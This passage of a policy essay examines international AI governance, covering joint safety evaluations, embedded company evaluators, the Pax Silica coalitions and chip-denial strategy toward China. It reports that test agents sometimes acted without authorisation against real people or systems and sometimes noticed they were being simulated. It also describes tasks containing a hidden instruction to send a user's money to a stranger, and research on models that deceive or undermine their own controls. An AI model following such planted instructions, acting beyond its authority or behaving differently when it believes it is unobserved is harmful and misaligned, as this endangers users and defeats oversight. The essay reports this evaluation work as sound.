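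Shared methods can partly replace joint tests. If Australia and Japan measure the same thing in the same way, each can use the other's results without sending staff. The network seems to have moved toward shared methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025.

The United States remains a member but did not take part in that latest exercise. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted the December 2025 meeting and promised two months later to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its annual budget is $10 million, about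 an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A centre close to the president may get Washington to act more easily, but other governments will have more reason to doubt what it tells them. As long as it publishes nothing, they can use its work only if it shares results with them privately.

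### What the joint tests found

The first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, so nobody had to negotiate access. According to NIST, the American standards agency, written records of the tests let members compare their methods and discuss how the differences affected the results. Members also ran the model on two testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, to start a discussion about making such tools work together. (Moonshot is Singaporean and unrelated to the Chinese developer of that name.) The second exercise had one part on cybersecurity and another on conversations in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the language part, in which Kenyan researchers noticed that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

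The third exercise tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Britain led the part on cybersecurity and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated English tasks, mostly from public collections, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

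Two models worked through the tasks as agents. Two other models and human annotators then judged each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer.

| Model | Role | Result, depending on the language |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks |
| Smaller, open-weight | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks |
| Large, closed | Judge | Disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks |
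| Smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with human annotators on 23–41% of tasks |

In the earlier test of conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards work less well when a model can act. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each model attempted the 156 tasks only once per language, so a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and small differences between languages could be due to chance.

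Seah and colleagues treat the lessons about method as the main result. The judging models were usually more lenient than people. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. A few agents also identified the setting as a simulation, which makes it harder to infer how they would behave with real bank accounts.

The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This complicates the best-shot rule, because the institute with the best test in English may have a poor one in Kiswahili. The best test has to come from different members for different languages, or from a leading institute that hires native speakers. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, did not take part.

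#### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests and sent the outputs to the others with instructions for annotation. France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of their own. There is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third.

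This arrangement is efficient if the only goal is one good result. But an institute that never runs the model has to trust the leaders' figures, much like a government that only reads the report. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and having each lead at least one part of the work. Their evidence doesn't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. A government that did would probably gain more confidence from being able to repeat the test than from being credited as a co-author.

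### What China's absence costs

The network loses less technical knowledge from China's absence than one might expect. Both later exercises covered Mandarin. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign testers can examine them without permission, and British and American testers assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3.

A testing group made up largely of American allies can't examine models that Chinese developers have not released, or learn much about how those developers train models and use them internally. The bigger problem is that Beijing has little reason to rely on the group's warnings, and it is the only government that can reliably stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model. If Beijing gave such a warning a 10% chance of being right, even a perfect test would rarely lead it to act.

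Including China would probably limit what members are willing to share. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply, while broader groups have less common ground. They therefore prefer many overlapping networks to a single world body. Such networks suit shared evaluation fairly well, because a country can stay out of one group without preventing another from working.

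The widest existing channel is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN, the EU, the OECD and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second edition followed in February 2026. In a passage that Kerry and colleagues quote, the International AI Safety Report says that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate."

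The report's experts review published research and don't test models themselves, so they can't warn governments early about an ability that nobody has yet described. They provide a common account of the evidence that an official in Beijing or Washington can cite without relying on the other side's laboratory. The *Singapore Consensus* provides a similar common account of research priorities. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions took part in the first edition in 2025, and Singapore AISI describes a 2026 edition with a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

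Smaller groups can also run their own tests, as Singapore and South Korea did when they jointly examined whether agents leak data. The new dialogue between the American and Chinese governments might lead to a similar joint test. The two governments could safely start by testing an open-weight model's safeguards in several languages, since neither would have to grant access to its own country's models or reveal anything about weapons.

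### Evaluators inside the companies

Organizations outside government can also test models well. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

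Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

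METR soon used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

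OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits on access might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

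Even limited access of this kind can reveal things the network's joint tests can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. They can also depend on the company's monitoring, which nobody can assess by testing the finished model.

Private evaluators can also be well funded. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. A company can therefore provide access to its model, and a skilled nonprofit can test it, without any government involvement.

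#### What governments add

Governments can in principle compel a developer to cooperate, whereas a nonprofit depends on the company's continued consent. Most governments have not given their testers that power, though the EU's AI Office is an important exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacks the authority to act on what it discovers. American tests are also voluntary, including the tests of models' hacking ability for which the White House finalised a framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

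Governments also have secret knowledge that private testers can't lawfully access. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test what the company's models reveal about nuclear weapons. A nonprofit could not judge the most sensitive answers without help from such an agency.

Governments find it harder to accept test results from a private arrangement. A minister in Tokyo or Nairobi who reads METR's reports has to trust a foreign nonprofit about evidence that a foreign company has removed from them. A government that sends its own experts has more reason to believe the results, and British officials have already tested several American models before release under voluntary agreements. In some cases, though, METR may be more credible abroad than CAISI, because METR publishes its findings and does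 not report to the White House.

Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the decisive choices in international AI policy, however many companies and private organisations take part. In shared evaluation, only governments can decide what to do about the results, but other organisations can now do the testing, except where it requires secret knowledge.

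### Keeping dangerous tests secret

Sharing tests also spreads knowledge that could help an attacker. A good test for biological weapons contains expert questions and correct answers, and a good test of safeguards includes ways to get around them. If the questions leak, developers can also train models on them, which would make later scores meaningless. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute favours openness about the purposes and methods of tests but would withhold such details.

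The risk of leaks is an argument for having few members. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking sensitive material in a given year, a group of three has about a 6% chance of a leak and a group of ten about an 18% chance. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Running the tests can also be dangerous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites UK AISI's record of nineteen occasions, in ten test runs, when agents took unauthorised action against real people or systems. A less experienced institute might not notice such actions in time.

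The argument against a small group is that its results will convince fewer governments, and that outsiders may see mistakes it has missed. The third exercise supports the second point, because the automated judges did worst in the languages that the leading institutes knew least well. But that part of the exercise covered fraud and data leaks, mostly with tasks that were already public. Broad participation seems most useful for tests of language and local crime, which are fairly safe to share. Questions about weapons depend much less on local knowledge, so a small group loses less accuracy by keeping them secret.

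The network could therefore let a few institutes hold the dangerous material while all ten agree on methods and run the other tests. To reassure the other institutes, those few could let a visiting expert read a random sample of the material. If 20 of 200 questions were faulty, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about two thirds of the time, and the visitor would see only 5% of the material.

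That might satisfy Canada or Kenya, but it would be a poor way to convince China, since neither the United States nor China would want the other's experts to read even ten of its questions about weapons. The two countries could instead test the same open-weight model separately, each with its own secret questions, and exchange only their conclusions. If both concluded that the model was dangerous, other governments would have more reason to believe it than if only one had tested it.

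## Coalitions with several aims, and the case of Pax Silica

The five aims require different states, but a government may pursue several of them through one group of partners. The biggest current example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its participants have since signed three texts, each with its own purpose and list of signatories. If a coalition's aim determines its members, the lists should differ in ways that match the purposes.

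### The three texts

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). They agreed to depend less on unreliable suppliers and to cooperate on everything from minerals and energy to chips, transport and frontier models. They also wanted to protect sensitive technologies and counter dumping and overcapacity. Western governments often make these complaints about China, though the declaration doesn't name it.

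The Declaration sets no deadlines, quotas or penalties. The European Commission has confirmed that it is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Greece and Kazakhstan, joined around the same time.

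At that June summit, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, known as the AI Opportunity Statement. They support "pro-innovation regulation" and joint research and investment across borders, and they intend to explore exporting AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules. The signatories include Pax Silica members and other countries that want to work with Washington on AI.

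The third text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten signatories: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want to stop unauthorised transfers of technology and to treat the safety of ports, power systems and chip equipment as a shared responsibility. They also proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and one on secure industrial hubs.

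| Text | Main purpose | Signatories | What a government has to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Reliable supply chains for AI | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Minerals, energy, factories, technology or transport |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Light regulation, investment and wider use of AI | 35 | Mostly political support |
| San Francisco Declaration | Protection of technology and infrastructure | 10 at signing | Export controls, customs checks and security at key sites |

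### What a secure supply chain needs

The Declaration's main purpose isn't one of the five aims. To deny chips to a country, a coalition needs every supplier at one layer of the chip supply chain. To keep its own members supplied whatever outsiders do, it needs at least one supplier at every layer, with enough capacity to meet their needs. If *m* is what the members can supply at a layer, measured in chips per year, then:

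- output without outsiders = the smallest value of *m* across all layers

The two aims are closely related. In the six-state example, a chip factory needed C's machine and a component from either D or E, so the smallest groups that could keep a factory supplied were C with D and C with E. These were also the smallest groups that could block a denial of chips. This holds beyond the example, because any group that can supply a country by itself can defeat an attempt to cut it off.

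A coalition for secure supply should therefore have many kinds of members, including some with no chip industry. For each of the most important capabilities, the table shows which members on each list have a strong position. "None" means the group would have to rely on outsiders.

| Capability | Seven at launch | 25 by August 2026 | Ten at San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models and leading chip design | United States | United States | United States |
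| Fabrication, 5-nanometre or newer | South Korea; TSMC's plant in the United States | The same | The same |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | The same | The same |
| EUV lithography | None | Netherlands | None |
| DUV lithography | Japan | Japan, Netherlands | Japan |
| Minerals | Australia | Australia, India, Kazakhstan, Chile | Australia, India |
| Gulf energy and investment | None | UAE, Qatar | UAE, Qatar |
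| Shipping and ports | Singapore | Singapore, UAE, Greece, Panama | Singapore, UAE |

None of the seven founders makes EUV equipment, so they could not have replaced the machines in their leading-edge chip factories by themselves. The later members filled that gap and strengthened the group in minerals, energy and transport. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* also finds that membership is geared to capabilities. It adds that at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds, a contribution that a map of the chip industry would not show.

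Panama's membership makes sense because of its canal. In August the State Department invited bids for the "Silicon Highway", a system to verify cargo that would begin in Panama. The department proposed up to $50 million for it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a plan to combine customs declarations with shipping records and use AI to pick out suspicious shipments. Companies with trusted cargo would get faster processing. Such a system could speed up supply among members and help catch smuggled chips, so Panama could serve both aims.

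Minerals are the weakest part of the supply plan. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. If Pax Silica's members used 80% of the world's supply and controlled all of the 10% that China doesn't have, they could meet only an eighth of their needs without China. New mines and refineries take years to build, so for now the members still depend on China, the supplier they most want to replace.

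#### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan has the biggest role in making AI chips, but its status is the least clear in the lists of Pax Silica participants. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest at the launch, along with the EU, Canada and the OECD. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. That total of 26 is one more than the 25 signatories ITIF counts, and the figures agree if Taiwan takes part without being a signatory.

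Taiwan's absence from the list of signatories does the group little practical harm. The members need TSMC to keep making their chips and to refuse certain customers, and Taiwan can arrange both under its own law. If Taiwan signed, the group would face a diplomatic dispute with Beijing, which some members would rather avoid.

The Dutch case is harder to explain by capabilities. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* noted in early 2026 that the Netherlands had not signed, although ASML makes the country crucial to semiconductors. Elcano lists the Netherlands among the members at launch, but it wasn't one of the seven signatories. It joined in June, when it was already lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act. The Netherlands evidently thought it could promise to cooperate on supply chains and still refuse to let Washington decide its exports.

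The Netherlands did not sign in San Francisco either. American officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign later that week, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese account of reports by the Financial Times and Euronews. It is unclear whether they did. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine other participants, but that count may include only those at the ceremony.

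Without the Netherlands, the ten signatories can't cut off China's access to either kind of lithography. They could cut off its access to high-bandwidth memory, since South Korea and the United States have both signed, and that might be enough to deny China chips for a year or two. But those two countries could do the same without the other eight. To deny China chips for a long time, the coalition would most need the Netherlands, which is not one of the ten.

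#### A list that needs no capabilities

The AI Opportunity Statement fits the theory in a different way. Any government can support investment and light regulation, so the text gives Washington no reason to turn away a willing signatory, and the statement has the longest list of signatories.

A large group committed to light regulation could obstruct a standards club. In the earlier example, a club with a demanding standard needed about 27% of the market to make a developer adopt the standard worldwide. States with more than about 73% of the market could therefore block it by staying out together. But the 35 governments have not promised to stay out of such a club, and several may regard safety tests as compatible with innovation. The EU insists that its laws are not open to negotiation with Washington, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

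### Allies first, aims second

An opposing explanation for all three lists is that a sponsor begins with the governments it trusts and then writes whatever text they will sign. On this view, the membership determines the aim, and any match between the two exists partly because the aim was written to suit the members.

The San Francisco list supports this view. Its ten signatories are the seven founders and three of the group's earliest recruits. Science|Business had already listed Qatar and the UAE as members in early 2026, and expected India to join the next month. A list drawn up to protect chip technology would probably have included the Netherlands and Taiwan before Qatar. The signing was at a "Founders Retreat", which also suggests that seniority in the group mattered.

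Some absences are also hard to explain by states' capabilities. Bean reports that critics have faulted the group for leaving out Canada and Mexico. Canada has large mineral reserves and was a guest at the launch, while Mexican factories assemble many of the servers that American data centres use. Both would strengthen a supply chain more than some of the current members do.

The texts have also changed to suit their expected signatories. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes European objections to vague definitions, to the term "super intelligence" and to possible limits on the EU's freedom to regulate. The final text has a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, as the Commission had wanted. 凤凰网 adds that the signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies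 or on binding restrictions on exports to China.

European governments had a particular reason to be cautious about broad definitions. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips, and some EU members got worse terms than others. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect, but European governments may still fear that a loose phrase such as "sensitive technology" will later let Washington decide what they can buy or sell.

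A small example shows when each explanation is likely to be right. Four states could contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 to an aim, and would accept demands no stricter than 10, 8, 3 and 1 respectively. An agreement's effect is the strictness of its demands multiplied by its members' combined contributions.

| Strictness of the text | Members | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First state | 400 |
| 8 | First and second | 560 |
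| 3 | First, second and third | 270 |
| 1 | All four | 100 |

If contributions simply add up, the sponsor should choose a strictness of 8 and leave out the two reluctant states. But if the third state has the only lithography machine and the aim fails without it, the best possible text has a strictness of 3. The sponsor then has to weaken its demands, pay the third state to accept a stricter text, or try to coerce it.

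The aim therefore determines the members most clearly when willing states can replace reluctant ones. A reluctant state that is indispensable, such as the Netherlands, has a large say over the aim. Washington can write a strict text without the Netherlands or a milder one with it, and the MATCH Act is an attempt to get both Dutch lithography and strict controls.

The timing is some evidence that members don't simply determine a coalition's aims. The seven founders settled the Declaration's text in December 2025, so governments that joined later accepted terms they had not written. Most of those known to have joined from June onward brought something the text calls for. The sponsor's friendships seem to better explain who the first members were, while the capabilities the sponsor lacked seem to better explain who joined later.

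The scope of Pax Silica was disputed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators saw it as a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints, while the State Department maintained that it was always about AI more broadly. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), officials first described it as a group of nations home to the most advanced technology companies. That description fits South Korea and the Netherlands but hardly fits Kazakhstan or Panama, so either the purpose widened after the launch or the first description was too narrow.

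### China's organisation and the demand to choose

China has taken the opposite approach to membership. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Xi used it to promote Chinese open-weight technology as a challenge to American influence.

China is the only indispensable member of an organisation that spreads the use of Chinese models, because it can supply the models itself. Every other country that adopts them adds some customers and influence, so the organisation can admit almost anyone. A group that depends on secrecy or export controls has to be more selective.

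Chinese officials use this contrast as an argument. On 16 November a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation in the countries that do it. This is partly true of supply chains, because members would have to build costly replacements for what China now sells them. The argument describes Chinese policy less well. The Jerusalem Post reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would undercut an organisation built on sharing them.

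Breadth also has limits. As of 23 October, the EU had received no formal invitation to join, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model without being a member, so governments that join presumably want something else, such as training, investment or good relations with Beijing.

The US State Department has drafted a letter telling governments that they can't belong to both camps. Reuters reviewed the draft, which addresses the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and urges them to "choose deliberately". The draft says of countries that sign up for competing initiatives, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," but it doesn't name China. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the department would send the letter.

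Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. It has large mineral reserves, shares a long border with China and trades heavily with it. In June, the United States welcomed Kazakhstan as the first Pax Silica member in Central Asia.

Whether a demand for exclusive membership makes sense depends on what Washington wants from Kazakhstan. If the goal is secure supply, Washington wants minerals, which are equally useful whichever organisations the Kazakh government has joined, and expelling the country would only shrink the group's supply. If the goal is to deny China technology, a member with close ties to Beijing could pass on controlled technology or information about planned restrictions. But Kazakh customs officers could also help stop chips from crossing the border, and they would have less reason to do so after an expulsion.

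A less drastic rule would keep such a country out of the working group on technology security but let it take part in mineral projects. The American group would then require members to be exclusive only in areas where divided loyalty does harm.

The demand would also drive away some states that Washington could otherwise keep. For example, a country that values the American group at 5 and the Chinese one at 4 would stay with Washington if forced to choose. A country that values them at 5 and 6 would leave, even though it would have preferred to belong to both. Governments that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have the least to lose by leaving, because the statement is symbolic, while Pax Silica members have access to joint investment projects.

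### Where the aims conflict

The disagreement over Kazakhstan resembles a larger one over China, which is the target of a coalition that denies chips but a necessary member of one that seeks a long training pause.

| Aim | China's place | What denying chips to China does to this aim |
|---|---|---|
| Secure supply | Main supplier of rare earths | Gives China a reason to cut off minerals |
| Training pause | Indispensable to any pause longer than several months | Slows Chinese developers, but may make Beijing less willing to join |
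| Standards club | Useful but not always necessary | Creates an incentive to comply if compliance restores access |
| Verification between rivals | Inspected state | Encourages smuggling and home production, which are harder to count |
| Shared evaluation | Useful | Adds to distrust of American findings |

The first conflict is within Pax Silica. The Jerusalem Post reports that China has already used its near-monopoly on critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs. If the group tightens controls on chip technology before its members have other sources of rare earths, China can respond by restricting minerals, the layer where the members are weakest. Building mines and refineries first would make the members safer, but it would give Chinese chipmakers more time to stockpile tools.

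The conflict between denial and a pause is less simple, because chip controls that slow China's developers also let the United States pause for longer before they catch up. If the lag between the two countries grew from six months to 18, an American pause could last 18 months without China's participation. Denial would then have partly replaced Chinese membership.

Denial also changes what each government gains by racing. In the earlier game each side valued both stopping at 10, both racing at 2 and stopping alone at 0. Suppose China originally valued racing alone at 12, so that it would race whatever the United States did. If a shortage of chips cuts that value to 8, China does better by stopping whenever it thinks the chance that the United States will stop, *p*, is above one half:

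- 10*p* > 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > ½

Chip denial could therefore make China more willing to stop, but it may also convince Beijing that Washington wants permanent superiority, which would lower *p*. Successful denial may also remove the United States' own interest in an agreement. If a larger lead raises the value the United States puts on racing alone from 6 to 12, Washington goes from preferring a mutual halt, given enough trust, to racing whatever China does.

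A standards club can include or exclude China. It can start without China, because foreign markets already have leverage over American developers, and offer membership later. But its rules would have to apply equally to every country, because Beijing would gain nothing by meeting safety standards that officials used as a pretext for keeping Chinese products out.

### Separate coalitions for separate aims

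The simplest solution is to pursue each aim through a separate group. A government can deny chips through one group, set standards through another and discuss limits with its rival in a third. Each group then needs only the members its aim requires, and a quarrel in one doesn't have to end the others.

The Cold War is an encouraging precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During that time, the United States also negotiated several arms treaties with the Soviet Union. In 1987, the year the two countries signed the INF Treaty, American lawmakers were demanding penalties against Toshiba because a subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

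The two policies were easier to separate then than they would be now, because the INF Treaty limited missiles and the export controls covered many other goods. But a training pause would limit the use of the same chips that the denial coalition refuses to sell. Chinese negotiators would almost certainly ask for those chips, and American negotiators would have to decide whether the two matters were separate.

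Washington already follows this approach to some extent, since it leads Pax Silica while holding an AI dialogue with Beijing. The San Francisco ceremony took place in the same month as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which shows that the coalition and the dialogue can coexist while the talks require little of either side. The draft letter would make separation harder for other countries, because membership of a Chinese-led group would count as evidence of disloyalty whatever the group does.

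### Admitting the rival later

A second approach is to start with a small group of like-minded states, write the rules, and invite the rival once the rules work. Naím recommended roughly this for minilateral groups in general. MIRI's plan for a pause instead makes the United States and China the first members of its council, with others joining later.

A major power can join a treaty late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but China joined only in 1992. Most countries already belonged by then, and China could keep its weapons because the treaty recognised it as one of five nuclear powers. A coalition that wanted to stop a frontier AI developer's training would be unlikely to offer the developer such generous terms.

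The greater difficulty is how long a coalition can wait for a state to join. Twenty-two years may be acceptable when the aim is to keep the number of nuclear states low, but if the best Chinese developers are about six months behind, a coalition for a pause needs China almost from the start. A standards club can wait longer, because it does some good in its members' markets before China joins.

The founders also need to settle the terms of admission early. If every founder must approve a new member and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, ten founders will all agree about 35% of the time, but 25 will only about 7%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. A rival has little reason to prepare for membership if any founder can refuse it at the last moment. Published conditions and a majority vote would make the invitation more believable.

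Pax Silica would be a poor starting point for this approach. Its members want to depend less on outside suppliers, of which China is the most important, and the published Declaration has no procedure for admitting new members. China could join a club for testing or safety standards without changing the club's purpose, but its membership in Pax Silica would conflict with one of the group's aims.

### Chip access in return for restraint

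The third approach uses denial to bring China into an agreement. Members refuse to sell China advanced chips, then promise to supply them if China limits training and admits inspectors. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is a general version of this idea.

The main problem is that nobody can easily take chips back. Suppose the coalition delivers chips each year for ten years, and each delivery is worth 3 to China. Breaking the agreement would gain China 4 at the start, and 1 more after each delivery, because it would have more chips to train with. After *n* deliveries, China keeps its promise as long as:

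- 3(10 − *n*) > 4 + *n*

The condition holds after six deliveries, when the remaining chips are worth 12 and cheating is worth 10. It fails after seven, when the figures are 9 and 11. The bargain is therefore weakest when China has received the most. The coalition could extend it before then, so that China always has a valuable delivery to lose.

It could also rent out computing power instead of selling chips. Chinese companies would use data centres in member states, and the hosts could cut them off if China broke the agreement. In the example, the gain from cheating would stay at 4, and China would keep its promise until after the eighth year. Remote access, which weakens an ordinary policy of denying chips, would be an advantage here. Beijing might reject the arrangement because it would leave Chinese companies dependent on foreign governments.

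China also has to believe the offer. Exporters need the legal power to lift controls when China complies, and enough political support to use it. The MATCH Act would take that power away from the president for chipmaking equipment, which would make denial more durable but any promise to relax those controls less credible.

The coalition also can't bargain with access that its members already grant. Washington licenses some H200 sales to China without any published Chinese commitment to limit training, and each sale reduces what Washington could later offer in exchange for restraint.

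A bargain of this kind needs more members than denial does. The chokepoint holders have to withhold chips and tools together and then resume sales together. China has to accept limits, and someone has to verify that it complies. If South Korea kept selling memory while the others held back, or the Netherlands refused to resume sales when the others did, China would have reason to doubt the arrangement.

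### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known argument for combining these aims. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its AI supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Its opponents would eventually be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same terms.

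There is also a safety argument for denying chips to autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that it would give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to develop AI more carefully. Shared laws could then restrain competition among their own companies. In the terms used for a partial pause, the coalition would lengthen its rivals' *t*ᵢ and use some of the extra time to develop AI more slowly.

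The plan works best for denial. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States are all democracies and together have nearly all the chokepoints, so choosing members by their political system happens to bring in the states with the right capabilities. Democracies also have the practical advantage of already sharing intelligence and coordinating export rules.

Pax Silica has admitted the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan, so it isn't a coalition of democracies. The Gulf monarchies could host a large amount of compute and have money to invest in it, while Kazakhstan has minerals. If the group admitted only democracies, it would lose some of its supply and its best means of checking who uses Gulf data centres.

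Excluding autocracies would also not be enough for a long pause. The lead that Amodei wants to use has to exist first, and both governments and companies must choose to use it to slow down. An American developer that is 18 months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American developer. Without binding rules at home, the coalition's lead over China would do little to slow competition among its own companies.

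The most serious objection is that a rival facing permanent inferiority may attack before its position becomes permanent, as Katzke and Futerman argued about a race. Amodei answers that a sufficiently strong coalition can deter an attack and offer its rival a good deal. That may be right once the coalition's lead is large, but the coalition would first have to survive a period in which China could still hope to overturn that lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in part of the plan, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

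### The order in which to pursue the aims

A government that wants both denial and an eventual agreement has to consider how quickly its leverage will fade. Suppose foreign chips could triple China's computing power today, from 10 units to 30. If Chinese factories bring that computing power to 40 units in five years, adding the same 20 units of foreign chips would increase it by only half, to 60. An offer of chips in return for restraint is therefore likely to be worth more early than late.

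But an early offer is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Harack and colleagues expected detailed verification to take a few years of serious work. Governments could begin that work now, along with shared tests of open-weight models, because neither requires them to decide whether China will be a target or a partner. They could also start registering new chips before the number made outside TSMC's system grows.

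Standards could come next, through a club that publishes its conditions and lets China join by meeting them. Denial is harder to place in the sequence because it already exists and China is building replacements. The United States could keep its present controls while verification develops, but state which of them it would lift and what it would want in return. A government that chose permanent denial would not need to make such an offer, but it would have to rely on keeping China behind and would probably give up the chance of a long pause.
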